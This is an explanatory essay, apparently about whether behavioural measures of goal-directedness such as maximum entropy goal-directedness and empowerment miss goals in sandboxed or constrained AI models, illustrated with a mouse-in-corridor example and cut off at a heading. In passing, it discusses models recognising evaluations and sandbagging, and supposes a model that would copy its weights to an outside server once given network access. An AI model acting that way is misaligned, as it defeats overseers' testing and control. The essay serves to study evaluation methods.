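# Do behavioural measures of goal-directedness mistake constrained agents for non-agents?

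## How goal-directedness is judged from behaviour, and what a constraint changes

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system acts so as to bring about some outcome. People mostly judge it by watching what the system does, and the American psychologist William James gave an early account of how they do this in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings fly to a nearby magnet, but if a card covers the magnet's poles, they press against the card for as long as it stays there, although the way round its edge is short. Romeo, with a wall between him and Juliet, climbs it or finds some other way to reach her. James draws the same contrast between air bubbles and a frog under an upturned jar of water. The bubbles stay lodged at the top, while the frog explores, swims back down and gets out under the rim. Without an obstacle, Romeo and the filings both take the straight path, so an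 observer can tell them apart only by how they respond when something blocks it.

James concludes that the mark of a mind is pursuing future ends and choosing the means to them. Physiologists of his day applied the same test to headless frogs. Acid on the right knee makes such a frog wipe the spot with its right foot. If the experimenter cuts off that foot, the frog often uses its left foot instead, but sometimes it only moves the stump through the air, as expected of a simple trigger mechanism.

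Suppose that Romeo cannot get over, through or around the wall. At first he would still behave differently from the filings, since a creature with a purpose should respond to failure by trying something else, and the filings never do. But he will stop searching once he tires or learns that there is no way past, and he may never start if he already knows. An observer who arrives the next morning finds a man at rest beside a wall and filings at rest against a card, and James's test cannot distinguish them, because Romeo has no means left to choose between. James calls only actions that serve an end and show a choice of means "indubitable expressions of Mind", which leaves open whether other actions involve mind. A few lines later, though, he excludes many nervous performances from his book as "purely physiological". Inferring that there is no purpose because the test found none does little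 harm when deciding what to put in a textbook, but it would be a bad way to reason about a prisoner, who may have goals he cannot act on.

Evaluators of AI systems are often in the position of that late observer, because they run capable models as boxed systems, in isolated environments with limited tools and outside contact. If they mistake an effect of the box for a property of the model, they may release a system whose goals show only once it can act more freely.

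### Goals as a way of predicting

Several modern measures build on an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. His paper *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's moves: tracing the physics of its circuits, following its program, or working out the best move for a player who wants to win and knows the position. Dennett calls the third the intentional stance. He points out that its predictions depend on the system's goals, its constraints (in chess, the rules and the starting position) and the information it has.

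Ten years later, in *True Believers* (1981), Dennett set out the procedure. We treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want, and then predict that it will act to further those wants in light of those beliefs. For Dennett, if this procedure yields many reliable predictions of a system's behaviour, the system really does have beliefs and desires. We can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it works is an objective matter.

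For Dennett, attributing beliefs and desires to something must improve predictions of its behaviour over what one could have predicted anyway. Without this requirement, anything could count as goal-directed. His example is the lectern in his lecture room, which could be described as a rational being that wants above all to stay where it is. Dennett excludes it because everyone already knew that it would do nothing, and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

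That standard creates a difficulty for systems with few options. Strap the lecturer to the lectern, and one already knows where the lecturer will be. Chess gives a cleaner case. In a typical position a player has very many legal moves and perhaps half a dozen with anything to be said for them, so the assumption that the player wants to win narrows the field a great deal. But when a king in check has exactly one legal reply, the rulebook alone predicts the move. A grandmaster, a child and a program that picks at random will all play it. (What Dennett himself calls a "forced" move is different. There one move is clearly best but others are legal, and a player who finds it has shown something.)

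Dennett's discussion of thermostats suggests the same conclusion. A simple thermostat has so few links to the world that the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so it is hard to say that its "beliefs" are about heat. If it also had eyes, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel, fewer interpretations would fit. If that is right, removing some of a richly connected system's links to the world should allow more interpretations to fit, presumably including the interpretation that it has no goals.

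A common small example for calculating with these ideas is a mouse in a corridor of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle, there is cheese at one end, and the mouse can see which end. Its action set, the things it can choose, is "left" and "right". Its policy is the rule, possibly random, that turns what it observes into actions, such as "go towards the cheese" or "go towards the cheese four times out of five". A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show what directly influences what. Here one arrow runs from the position of the cheese to the mouse's move, and arrows from both run to whether the mouse eats.

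A behavioural measure is based on what a system does, not on its internal states. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines one such measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which scores how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than chance does. Bayesian tests compare the hypothesis that the system is an agent with the hypothesis that it is a mere device, and inverse reinforcement learning infers which reward would explain its behaviour. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a causal test, which checks whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects. The paper's example of a non-agent is a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe but would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

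### Five kinds of constraint

A constrained agent has goals, but its circumstances limit what it can do to achieve them. The kind of constraint matters because two constraints can keep a mouse equally far from a piece of cheese but affect its behaviour in quite different ways.

Suppose the cheese is on the right and someone bricks up the right-hand end, so the mouse can no longer choose "right". This is option removal. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (2023) formalises it with a "supervisor", which is any mechanism that disables actions in a given situation, even at random, so that the agent has to choose from a subset of its original actions. An evaluator does the same to an AI system by withholding the web browser or the permission to run code. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly defines an AI agent's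 action space as the tools, permissions and other systems within its reach.

Effect blocking instead leaves the corridor open but turns its floor into a treadmill, so the mouse can still choose to run right but stays where it was. The AI version depends on the harness, the software around a model that carries out its commands. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes the model as proposing or selecting an action, while the harness determines the conditions under which anything changes. For instance, a model may write an email that the harness records but never sends.

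Effect blocking comes in degrees. In Kenton and colleagues' version of the corridor, the floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right then brings the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. If the ice were worse and the mouse slipped half the time, both choices would give 0.50. The mouse would still move and sometimes eat, but its choice would no longer affect its chance of getting the cheese.

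A wall can block an action's effect or remove the action from the agent's options, depending on how the observer lists the available actions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid world in which an agent that moves into a wall stays in its square. All four directions remain on the list, so the wall blocks an effect. If the blocked direction were taken off the list, the same wall would remove an option. The question comes up often with language models, because a model without a browser can still write a request to open one. The answer determines how many choices the observer credits the system with, and any score that compares behaviour with chance depends on that number.

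Under an override, an overseer replaces some of the system's chosen actions. The mouse sets off to the right, and a hand picks it up and puts it down on the left. In an AI system, a monitoring program might swap a dangerous command for a harmless one. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the standard model of step-by-step decisions to cases where the executed action may differ from the one the policy chose. It shows that some common learning algorithms ignore the modifications, while others try, to varying degrees, to avoid the ones that lower their reward. Anyone who studies the resulting behaviour has to know which recorded actions came from the system and which from the overseer. A log of executed actions would show the mouse repeatedly going left, even though it chose to go right and the hand moved it.

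Limits on information can hide an agent's goal even when the agent is free to act. If cheese is behind one of two screens and its smell is sealed off, a hungry mouse that can choose either side will find it about half the time. Its moves don't show that it wants the cheese, because it can't tell which move leads there. Evaluators impose similar limits when they hide from an AI system who is running it or what lies outside its sandbox, but these limits are hard to enforce. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked an agent in one of its sandboxes to find out what it could about its surroundings. According to AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, the agent identified the institute by name and worked out that it was in an evaluation. Removing more information from the environment may not help, because an empty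 environment also suggests to the agent that it is being evaluated.

In the last case, the corridor is open, the floor is dry and the cheese is in plain view, but there is a cat beside the cheese. If the mouse has a third action, staying put, it will stay put. This is restraint, which means not taking an open option because of training or because the system expects someone to be watching. An AI model shows restraint when it has a browser but doesn't use it, either because its developers trained it not to or because it suspects a test. AISI raises the possibility that a model which recognises an evaluation might deliberately underperform to look less capable, which is known as sandbagging.

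Restraint differs from the other constraints because the agent can still take the option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an analysis, going back to Georg Henrik von Wright (1963), on which refraining from bringing something about means being able to bring it about and not doing so. A mouse behind bricks fails the first condition, so it is not refraining. The mouse that faces the cat meets both, and its staying put is itself behaviour. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) goes further and counts restraint and waiting as potentially "highly agentic", even when they involve little outward action. In AI evaluators' terms, restraint is a matter of propensity (what a system tends to do when it can) and does not change the system's capability (what it can do).

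Restraint can be evidence for or against a goal, depending on which goal is being tested. If the mouse stays put, that counts against the hypothesis that it wants only cheese, but fits very well with the hypothesis that it wants cheese and wants even more to avoid cats. An observer who hasn't noticed the cat will wrongly conclude that the mouse doesn't want the cheese. They will also be more confident in that conclusion than if a wall had blocked the corridor, because the open corridor makes the cheese seem easy to reach.

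### What a low score can mean

Suppose a measure gives the mouse a score near zero for wanting cheese. The score suggests that the mouse has no such goal only if both ends of the corridor were open, the cheese was in sight, there was no cat, and the mouse went towards the cheese about as often as away from it over many trials. Even then, the mouse might want the cheese but be bad at navigating corridors. Arghal and colleagues note that consistent failure may reflect limited capability rather than the absence of a goal.

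With the right-hand end bricked up, the same score is no evidence either way, because the mouse would go left whether or not it wanted cheese. If it does want cheese, its goal is latent, meaning that the mouse has the goal but its present behaviour does not show it. Reading the score as "no goal" would then be a false negative, which treats a system with goals as if it had none. MacDermott and colleagues warn against reading their own measure this way. They regard a score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, and write that "a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness." The observer may also have chosen the wrong variables, for example by scoring a mouse on cheese when it only ever wanted the warm corner.

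The mouse on the treadmill has no present influence, since nothing it does changes whether it eats. MacDermott and colleagues prove that their measure is zero in every case of this kind, and they count this as a virtue because they think a system cannot be goal-directed towards something it cannot affect. A score of zero is hard to fault as a description of the mouse's current influence, but it leaves open what the mouse will do once the belt stops, and an observer may have plenty of evidence about that. If the mouse runs towards the cheese day after day, whether the cheese is on the right or the left, it has a fairly obvious preference for the cheese even though it never gets any closer.

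## Whether a constraint removes agency or hides it

The mouse on the treadmill may still be an agent that can't reach its cheese, or it may stop being an agent while the belt runs. A score of zero is a false negative only if the constraint left the mouse's goals in place. Some philosophers would think it did, because they see agency as a disposition, which a thing can have without showing it. Many AI researchers tie agency to influence over the world, which a constraint can take away. On a more recent view, whether the mouse is still an agent depends on where the observer draws the line between the system and its surroundings.

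### Preferences behind a locked door

In *Of Power*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), Locke imagines a man who wakes up in a locked room with someone he has been longing to see, and is delighted to stay. Locke thinks nobody will doubt that the man stays voluntarily, although he is not free to leave. Liberty, for Locke, is the power to do something or not do it as one prefers. The lock takes away that power but doesn't change the man's preference. A tennis ball also lacks liberty, but only because it has no preferences at all.

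An observer who checks the next morning will find Locke's man in the locked room whether or not he likes the company. Some commentators doubt that his wish to stay helps keep him there, since the lock would have done so anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom* answers that an event can have two causes, each sufficient without the other. If that is right, a goal can be a cause of someone's behaviour even when no other behaviour was possible, but an observer can't identify the goal from that behaviour.

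Locke also holds that people can will only what they believe to be in their power. A man may prefer flying to walking, yet he never wills to fly. So a prisoner who wants to leave may never try the door if he knows it is locked. Likewise, if a boxed system knows the limits of its box, its failure to try anything is weak evidence that it has no interest in what lies outside.

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, replaces the lock with a man named Black, who wants Jones to do a certain thing and is an excellent judge of what Jones is about to decide. If Jones is about to decide otherwise, Black will force him to comply with a threat, a potion or direct interference with his brain. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black never intervenes. Frankfurt uses the case to argue against the principle that people are morally responsible for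 an action only if they could have done otherwise. Jones could not have done otherwise, but Frankfurt thinks he is just as responsible as he would have been without Black.

Responsibility differs from goal-directedness, but much of the case applies to both. Black acts as an override that is never triggered. Jones acts on his own reasons, so a lack of alternatives does not by itself stop someone from pursuing a goal. But an observer who records only what Jones finally does will learn nothing about those reasons, because Jones would have done the same thing whatever he wanted.

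Critics reply that Jones does have an alternative, since he could have begun to decide differently. Frankfurt suggests that Black might predict Jones's choice from a facial twitch that always comes before one choice and never before the other. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* sets out this "flicker" objection and Frankfurt's answer, which is that such a sign comes before the decision and a person isn't responsible for it. That may settle the ethical question, but the twitch is still the best available evidence of Jones's goals. An overseer who reads an AI model's proposed commands before replacing them has the same sort of evidence, and will lose it by keeping only the log of what the system finally did.

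### Hidden dispositions

A glass can be fragile even if it sits in a cupboard for a century and never breaks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) observes that an object does not seem to need any particular actual behaviour to have its dispositions. Packing material may keep the glass from breaking when someone drops it, but the glass is still fragile. Philosophers say that the packing masks the fragility, a term that *Teleological Dispositions* credits to Johnston. If having a goal is like being fragile, effect blocking masks the goal without removing it.

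Several philosophers treat human abilities in this way. In *Dispositional Abilities*, Whittle (2010) names Fara, Smith and Vihvelin as the leading examples. Smith argues that Jones, in Frankfurt's example, keeps his ability to do otherwise and Black merely masks it. Whittle separates global abilities, which people have across a range of circumstances, from local ones, which depend on their current circumstances. A pianist in a room without a piano has the global ability to play but not the local one. Similarly, a model without a browser may have a general tendency to look for information about itself online but currently have no way to act on it.

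In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), David Lewis calls the natural test for a disposition "simple indeed – but false", and credits the refutation to C. B. Martin. Under this test, a thing is disposed to give a response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response if it underwent the stimulus. Applied to a boxed system, the test is whether the system would pursue the goal if it had the chance.

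Testing for a disposition can change it. Lewis calls a disposition finkish if it would vanish as soon as someone put it to the test. For example, a sorcerer might protect a fragile glass by magically toughening it the instant anyone strikes it. The glass is fragile now, yet it would not break if struck. The reverse can also happen. If a sorcerer would shatter a sturdy glass at the first tap, the glass would break if struck even though it is not fragile now.

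Something similar can happen with AI. Suppose a company's software switches to a more cautious model whenever a session gains internet access. The original model might have misused the internet, but it never has access to it. Or suppose an evaluator gives a model network access and, in the same message, tells it to pursue some aim at all costs. If the model does so, the test may have created the goal it appears to have uncovered.

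Lewis repairs the analysis by asking what would happen if the glass kept, for long enough, the internal property that now makes it fragile. Cheng explains in *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* how this handles both sorcerers. The fragile glass would break if it kept its present structure. The sturdy glass would break too, but the sorcerer would cause the break, not anything about the glass.

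This repair is unusually practical for AI models, because an evaluator can change the tools available to a model while keeping its instructions and weights (the learned numbers that determine how it responds) fixed. It also prevents evaluators from attributing dispositions too easily. Enough retraining could make almost any model pursue almost any goal, so if any change were allowed, almost every model would count as having almost every goal. Sand is not fragile just because a glassmaker could turn it into a vase. The imagined change must therefore give the model new opportunities without altering the model itself.

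Holding the object fixed still does not deal with masks. In Bird's example, a person swallows a poison and then an antidote. The poison keeps all its properties and the person lives, so even Lewis's improved test wrongly implies that the poison was not disposed to kill. Choi denies that finks and masks refute the original analysis, because he thinks the conditional, properly understood, already excludes them. *Teleological Dispositions* objects that this makes it hard to see why so many philosophers have thought otherwise. *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, which tries to rescue a version of Lewis's account, reports that the conditional analysis is now widely considered false.

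An evaluator doesn't need a perfect definition, but constraints that hide agency still create a practical problem, because lifting one may leave another in place. If a model is given a browser but doesn't use it because it suspects a test, the test has removed one constraint, the lack of a browser, and added another, the model's suspicion.

Constraints inside the agent are harder still. *Finking Frankfurt*, by Cohen and Handfield, argues that Smith's reply works for a device planted by an outsider but not for Frankfurt's willing addict, who is happy to take a drug that his addiction would make him take anyway. The addict's obstacle to doing otherwise is part of him, and safety training is similarly part of a model. Removing a sandbox leaves the model's weights unchanged, but undoing the training changes them, so we can no longer claim to be observing the same model with more room to act.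 Philosophers disagree about whether something inside an object can mask its dispositions. Training a model never to open a browser may hide its tendency to open one or remove that tendency, and the analogy with a packed glass doesn't settle which.

### Agency as influence

A separate line of research measures what an agent is able to bring about. Its central quantity is empowerment. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) defines this as the most information that an agent's actions can carry to its own later sensor readings. If A is the action and S is the later sensor reading, the mutual information I(A; S) is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about S. Empowerment is the largest value of I(A; S) over all the ways of choosing A. If every action has one definite result, empowerment is log₂ n, where n is the number of results that the agent can tell apart.

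In the dry corridor the mouse can end up at either end, so its empowerment is log₂ 2, or one bit. If someone removes "right" from its options, it can reach only one end and its empowerment falls to log₂ 1, or zero. Empowerment is also zero on the treadmill, where the mouse stays in the middle whichever way it runs. On ice where it slips a quarter of the time, empowerment is about 0.19 bits, because the uncertainty from slipping subtracts 0.81 bits from the original one bit. If the mouse slips half the time, its empowerment is zero.

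If a wall blocks the way right but the mouse can still push against it and stay where it is, the mouse has two distinguishable results, "middle" and "left", and therefore one bit of empowerment. It can no longer reach cheese on the right, but its empowerment is unchanged because empowerment depends on the number of distinguishable results, not their value.

Longer plans work the same way. Salge and colleagues describe a grid world in which an agent can step in four directions or stand still. Five steps allow 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences, but on an open floor these lead to only 61 squares, so five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.9 bits. In a cell with walls on all four sides, every sequence ends on the same square, so empowerment is zero.

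Salge and colleagues describe zero empowerment as "equivalent to the agent's death". That description fits a bacterium better than a prisoner in a straitjacket, who still wants to get out despite having no influence for the moment. But anyone who thinks agency is influence should accept that zero is also the correct score for a boxed system if nothing it does makes a difference.

The result is weak evidence about goals, though, because Salge and colleagues calculate empowerment as if the agent could pick any of its actions, and ignore the policy it actually follows. A hungry mouse and a mouse that wanders at random have the same empowerment if they stand on the same square. Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, even find that committing to a goal may reduce an agent's empowerment. For example, a mouse that follows the smell of food into a dead end has fewer places to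 go next.

So a low empowerment score shows that a system is not an agent only if agency requires influence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) comes close to requiring this. It defines agency as "observable goal-directed behavior" in which a system consistently steers outcomes towards targets despite obstacles. A fully boxed system steers no outcomes, so it doesn't meet the definition, whatever it would do outside the box. Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, defines agency partly as striving for empowerment and curiosity. A system with no empowerment could still strive for it, for example by searching for a way out of its box.

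In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues give a more careful account, with three "pillars of agency" that are each a matter of degree: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the opportunities for action that a system's surroundings give it, and a system with more of them faces more numerous and complex choices. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. A system needs all three to be an agent, so removing any one of them removes its agency.

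On this account, a tight enough sandbox makes a system less of an agent, so a measure of agency should give it a lower score. But the system may be as goal-directed as before. A chess program that prefers winning to losing would presumably keep that preference if someone disconnected it from the board. A score that falls to zero is therefore correct as a measure of agency but not as a measure of goal-directedness. Many disputes about sandboxed systems may come from using one word for both.

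Bengio and colleagues are reluctant to rely on limited affordances alone. Their proposed "Scientist AI" only estimates the probabilities of answers to questions, which leaves it very little scope for action, and they also design its training to keep it from acquiring goals. One reason they use both protections is that agency comes in degrees. They also warn that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal and having other software carry out the answers. This could quickly restore the system's affordances without any change to the model.

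### Where the system ends

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that measuring a system's agency requires first choosing a reference frame. By their definition, choosing a frame means deciding where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables to use in working out what caused its actions, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

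Their examples show that each decision can be made in more than one way. The boundary of a person holding a stick may or may not include the stick. A wall that topples under a wrecking ball does something, in a sense, but most people would attribute the action to the ball and its operator. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° could have the goal of setting it to 20°, just as a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill, so the observer needs a principle for dismissing such goals as empty. A fixed policy looks adaptive because it gives different outputs for different inputs, but it also looks rigid because it always gives the same output for the same input.

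Suppose a model writes emails that its harness stores and never sends. If the boundary encloses only the model, the emails are its outputs. They change when its instructions change, and they may be well chosen to persuade the people they address, so by most standards the model could be an agent. If the boundary also encloses the sandbox, the combined system has no outputs, whatever happens inside it. One could still say that this system has the goal of doing nothing, but that is no more informative than attributing a goal to the broken thermostat.

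The choice of variables matters in the same way when an overseer overrides a model's commands. If the causal model contains only the commands that ran, the replacements come from the overseer, and the overseen model may seem to do nothing of its own. Adding a variable for the commands the overseen model proposed shows its contribution.

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary and leave open which principles for choosing one are defensible. They also say that their argument is philosophical and that they have not yet given a formal definition or proof.

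But a measurement can be relative without being arbitrary. A passenger has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, and both are facts that anyone can check.

Where to draw the boundary also depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Someone deciding whether to give a model more tools will keep the model and change the sandbox, so they should draw the boundary around the model. A company that is sure it will only ever run the model inside its harness has good reason to assess the two together.

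### Whether there is anything objective to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, concluding that "goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively". They support this conclusion partly with counterexamples to MacDermott and colleagues' measure and criticism of attempts to read goals from a model's internal states, but their general argument depends on neither. It starts from the difficulty of saying what a goal is. A mouse that heads for the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, the protein in it or an end to its hunger. Each description of its goal predicts the same run down the corridor, and an observer can always add another detail that the run doesn't test.

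Rajcic and Søgaard add that real agents respond to one another. If two mice compete for the cheese and one walks away, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Modelling such reasoning quickly becomes intractable, and the simplifications that make it manageable also affect the result. They infer that a score describes how well a system fits a modelling framework, not a property the system has by itself.

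Much of this is compatible with a modest kind of objective measurement. Once an observer has fixed the goal, the variables and the method, the score no longer depends on the observer. Rajcic and Søgaard appeal to Dennett for the idea that several interpretations of a system can be equally good, but Dennett also held that how well an interpretation predicts is objective. Some ambiguities also don't need to be resolved. An observer who can't tell whether the mouse wants cheddar or any cheese may still be sure that it isn't after the water bowl. If a calculation is too long to carry out, the method is limited, but there may still be something to calculate.

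Rajcic and Søgaard accept part of this and are open to using the measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. They propose watching systems in realistic simulations, including how their behaviour unfolds "under varying constraints". That would help with boxed systems whether or not one shares their scepticism, because a goal hidden under one set of constraints may show under another.

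### When a low score is an undercount

Suppose a model would copy its weights to an outside server as soon as it had a network connection, but an evaluator tests it without one. It makes no attempt, so it scores zero. If goals are dispositions, that score is too low, because the model already has the tendency and lacks only the opportunity. If agency is influence, zero may be correct, but only until the model gets a connection. Bengio and colleagues' account is compatible with both readings, since the model has few affordances and may have a strong preference.

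On Abel and colleagues' view, a score can undercount agency only relative to a frame, and the claim that it does is better supported if the boundary is drawn around the model than around the whole sandbox. Rajcic and Søgaard would deny that the score missed an objective property, but they could still fault it for predicting badly. They also warn that "absence of measurement isn't evidence of absence".

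An evaluator who is about to lift the constraint should care most about the disposition, because releasing a model changes its circumstances. But any idle system might have a goal that its situation conceals, so that possibility alone is not evidence of a hidden goal. To call a particular score an undercount, an evaluator has to name the goal, identify the constraint that conceals it, and give some reason to expect that the same model, with the same weights and instructions, would pursue the goal once that constraint was gone.

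## Maximum entropy goal-directedness and the number of available actions

An evaluator needs to know what a system could have scored before saying that its score is too low. For maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), the evaluator can calculate this by hand in small cases and see how each kind of constraint affects the score.

### How the score works

The analyst first chooses a variable to treat as a decision, such as whether the mouse goes towards the cheese or away from it. They also choose a target variable that the mouse might care about, such as whether it gets the cheese. Then they propose a utility function over the target, say +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese.

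Knowing that the mouse wants cheese isn't enough to predict what it will do, because it might be clumsy. MacDermott and colleagues therefore make one prediction for each average utility that some policy could achieve. The prediction is the policy that achieves that utility and is otherwise as random as possible. This policy describes a mouse that wants cheese, has that level of skill at getting it, and has no other tendencies.

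When there is only one decision, these policies are all Boltzmann policies, in which the probability of each action is proportional to exp(β × the action's expected utility), where β is a "rationality parameter". At β = 0 the mouse moves at random. The higher β is, the more reliably it takes the best action, and a negative β describes a mouse that avoids cheese.

The analyst picks whichever of these policies best predicts the mouse's actual moves, and compares it with a uniform guess that gives every action the same probability:

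MEG(π, U) = max E[ Σ ( log p(D) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the mouse's real policy and U is the utility function. The sum runs over the decisions D, and n is the number of actions available at each. The maximum is over the predicting policies, and p(D) is the probability such a policy assigns to the action the mouse takes, given what the mouse observes. E is the average over the mouse's actual behaviour. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

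If a mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, the best predictor also assigns that move probability 0.8, which requires β = log 2. The predictor's average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A uniform guess gets log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats.

The paper interprets the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. On that reading, a run by the 0.8 mouse typically multiplies the odds in favour of the cheese hypothesis by e^0.19, or about 1.2. Starting from even odds, it takes about 24 such runs to reach 100 to 1. Each run by the perfect mouse doubles the odds, so it needs only seven.

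In longer tasks, an action's value depends on what the system does next. The paper's algorithm works backwards from the last step to find the best predictor for a given β. It then raises β if the real system's utility is higher than the predictor's, and lowers β if it is lower. Accuracy has a single peak as β varies, so this procedure finds it.

If the analyst doesn't know the goal, a second algorithm searches a class of utility functions, such as those a small neural network can represent, for the one that gives the highest score. For a target with only two values, cheese or no cheese, there are effectively three candidates: wanting cheese, wanting to avoid it and not caring. Rescaling the utilities makes no difference, because β adjusts to compensate. Searching a neural network's utility functions is harder and may miss the best one. The score is then only a lower bound, so a system can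 look less goal-directed than it is even if nothing constrains it.

### Fewer options, lower ceiling

MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is never negative and never exceeds the sum of log n over all decisions. A system reaches the upper limit if it follows the only optimal policy, or the only worst one. (A mouse that unfailingly avoids cheese is as easy to predict as one that unfailingly finds it. The paper mentions that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.)

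Removing options lowers this limit. A decision with one available action contributes at most log 1, which is zero, so the mouse in the bricked-up corridor scores zero whatever it wants. Ten free choices between two actions allow a score of up to 10 × log 2 ≈ 6.93 nats. If a sandbox forces eight of the ten, the limit falls to 1.39 nats. A system that picks the uniquely best action at every opportunity reaches the limit in both cases, but the odds in favour of its having the goal are 1,024 to 1 in the first and only 4 to 1 in the second.

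An obvious correction is to divide the score by its upper limit. The system then gets 1 both times, which is a fairer measure of how consistently it pursued the goal. But two good choices in a row could easily be luck, and the ratio doesn't show how few choices there were. If all ten choices are forced, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. That seems right to me for a system that had no choices, but software that replaces the undefined result with zero would produce a false negative.

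Removing options can also raise the score. If k of n available actions achieve the goal equally well and the system always takes one of them, it scores log(n/k). With four actions, two of which work, the score is log 2, or 0.69. Removing one of the working actions leaves three actions, one of which works, so a system that still succeeds scores log 3, or 1.10. Removing the two useless actions instead reduces the score to zero, because the system can't fail. A constraint that leaves a single, difficult way to reach the goal can therefore make the goal easier to detect.

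A system can also cause the same loss of evidence itself. *From Prediction to Self* (2026) studies a small neural network that chooses actions and predicts what it will sense next. "Agency gain" is how much the predictions improve when they take the network's own action into account. When the researchers trained the policy directly to increase this gain, it settled on a nearly constant action and the gain fell to about zero, because knowing a constant action doesn't improve the predictions. The paper concludes that agency gain measures the value of "action variation, not action existence", and the same is broadly true of the evidence that goes into MEG.

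### When actions have no effect

The treadmill mouse can still choose between two directions, so the upper limit stays at 0.69, but the mouse scores zero. If nothing it does affects whether it gets the cheese, every policy has the same expected utility. The most random policy with that expected utility is the uniform guess, and subtracting the uniform guess from itself gives zero. The mouse's actual moves therefore don't affect its score, even if it runs towards the cheese every day.

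A mouse that sees the cheese and always tries to reach it scores 0.69 on a slippery floor, as long as it slips the wrong way less than half the time. If it slips a quarter of the time, choosing the right direction has an expected utility of +0.5, compared with +1 on a dry floor, and choosing the wrong one has −0.5. Doubling β makes up for this exactly. The score drops to zero only when the mouse slips half the time, whereas empowerment declines steadily as the floor gets slipperier. MEG is therefore robust to partial effect blocking, provided that the analyst records which way the mouse tried to go. If they record only where it ended up, a mouse that slips a quarter of the time scores 0.13.

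A wall across one end gives an intermediate score. Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse can push against the wall on the right but can't get through. When the cheese is on the left, a hungry mouse goes left, which is evidence of goal-directedness. When the cheese is on the right, neither direction reaches it, so those trials add nothing to the score, even if the mouse always pushes at the wall. Averaged over both kinds of trial, the mouse scores 0.35. If the analyst had removed "right" from the list of actions, the same wall would have reduced the score to zero.

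Maximum entropy goal-directedness is also zero if the mouse can't tell which side the cheese is on and both sides are equally likely. The mouse's choice still affects the outcome, but every policy succeeds half the time, so the uniform guess is again the only predictor.

The table compares these cases, with the cheese equally likely to be on either side and all scores in nats.

| Mouse | Score | Limit from counting actions | Highest score any policy could get |
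|---|---|---|---|
| Wants cheese, open corridor | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Moves at random, open corridor | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Wants cheese, only one action available | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wants cheese, treadmill | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Wants cheese, wall across one end | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Wants cheese, cannot tell where it is | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |

Dividing by the limit from counting actions would give the treadmill mouse 0/0.69, the same as the mouse that moves at random. Dividing by the last column gives 0/0 for the treadmill mouse and 0 for the random one, which distinguishes a mouse that could not have shown a goal from one that could have but didn't. The last column is harder to calculate because it depends on what the actions do, but an evaluator who built the sandbox often has that information. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) takes a related approach by comparing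 a system's performance with the best its capabilities allow.

An evaluator could also score the treadmill mouse's choices as if it had made them in an ordinary corridor. A mouse that always runs towards the cheese would then score 0.69. This assumes that the mouse would behave the same way on solid ground, and it requires a working model of the ordinary corridor. A log of past behaviour isn't enough to compute MEG, because the evaluator must also be able to test other policies in the environment. For a boxed AI system with goals outside the box, the evaluator would have to simulate the world outside.

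### Choosing a nearer target

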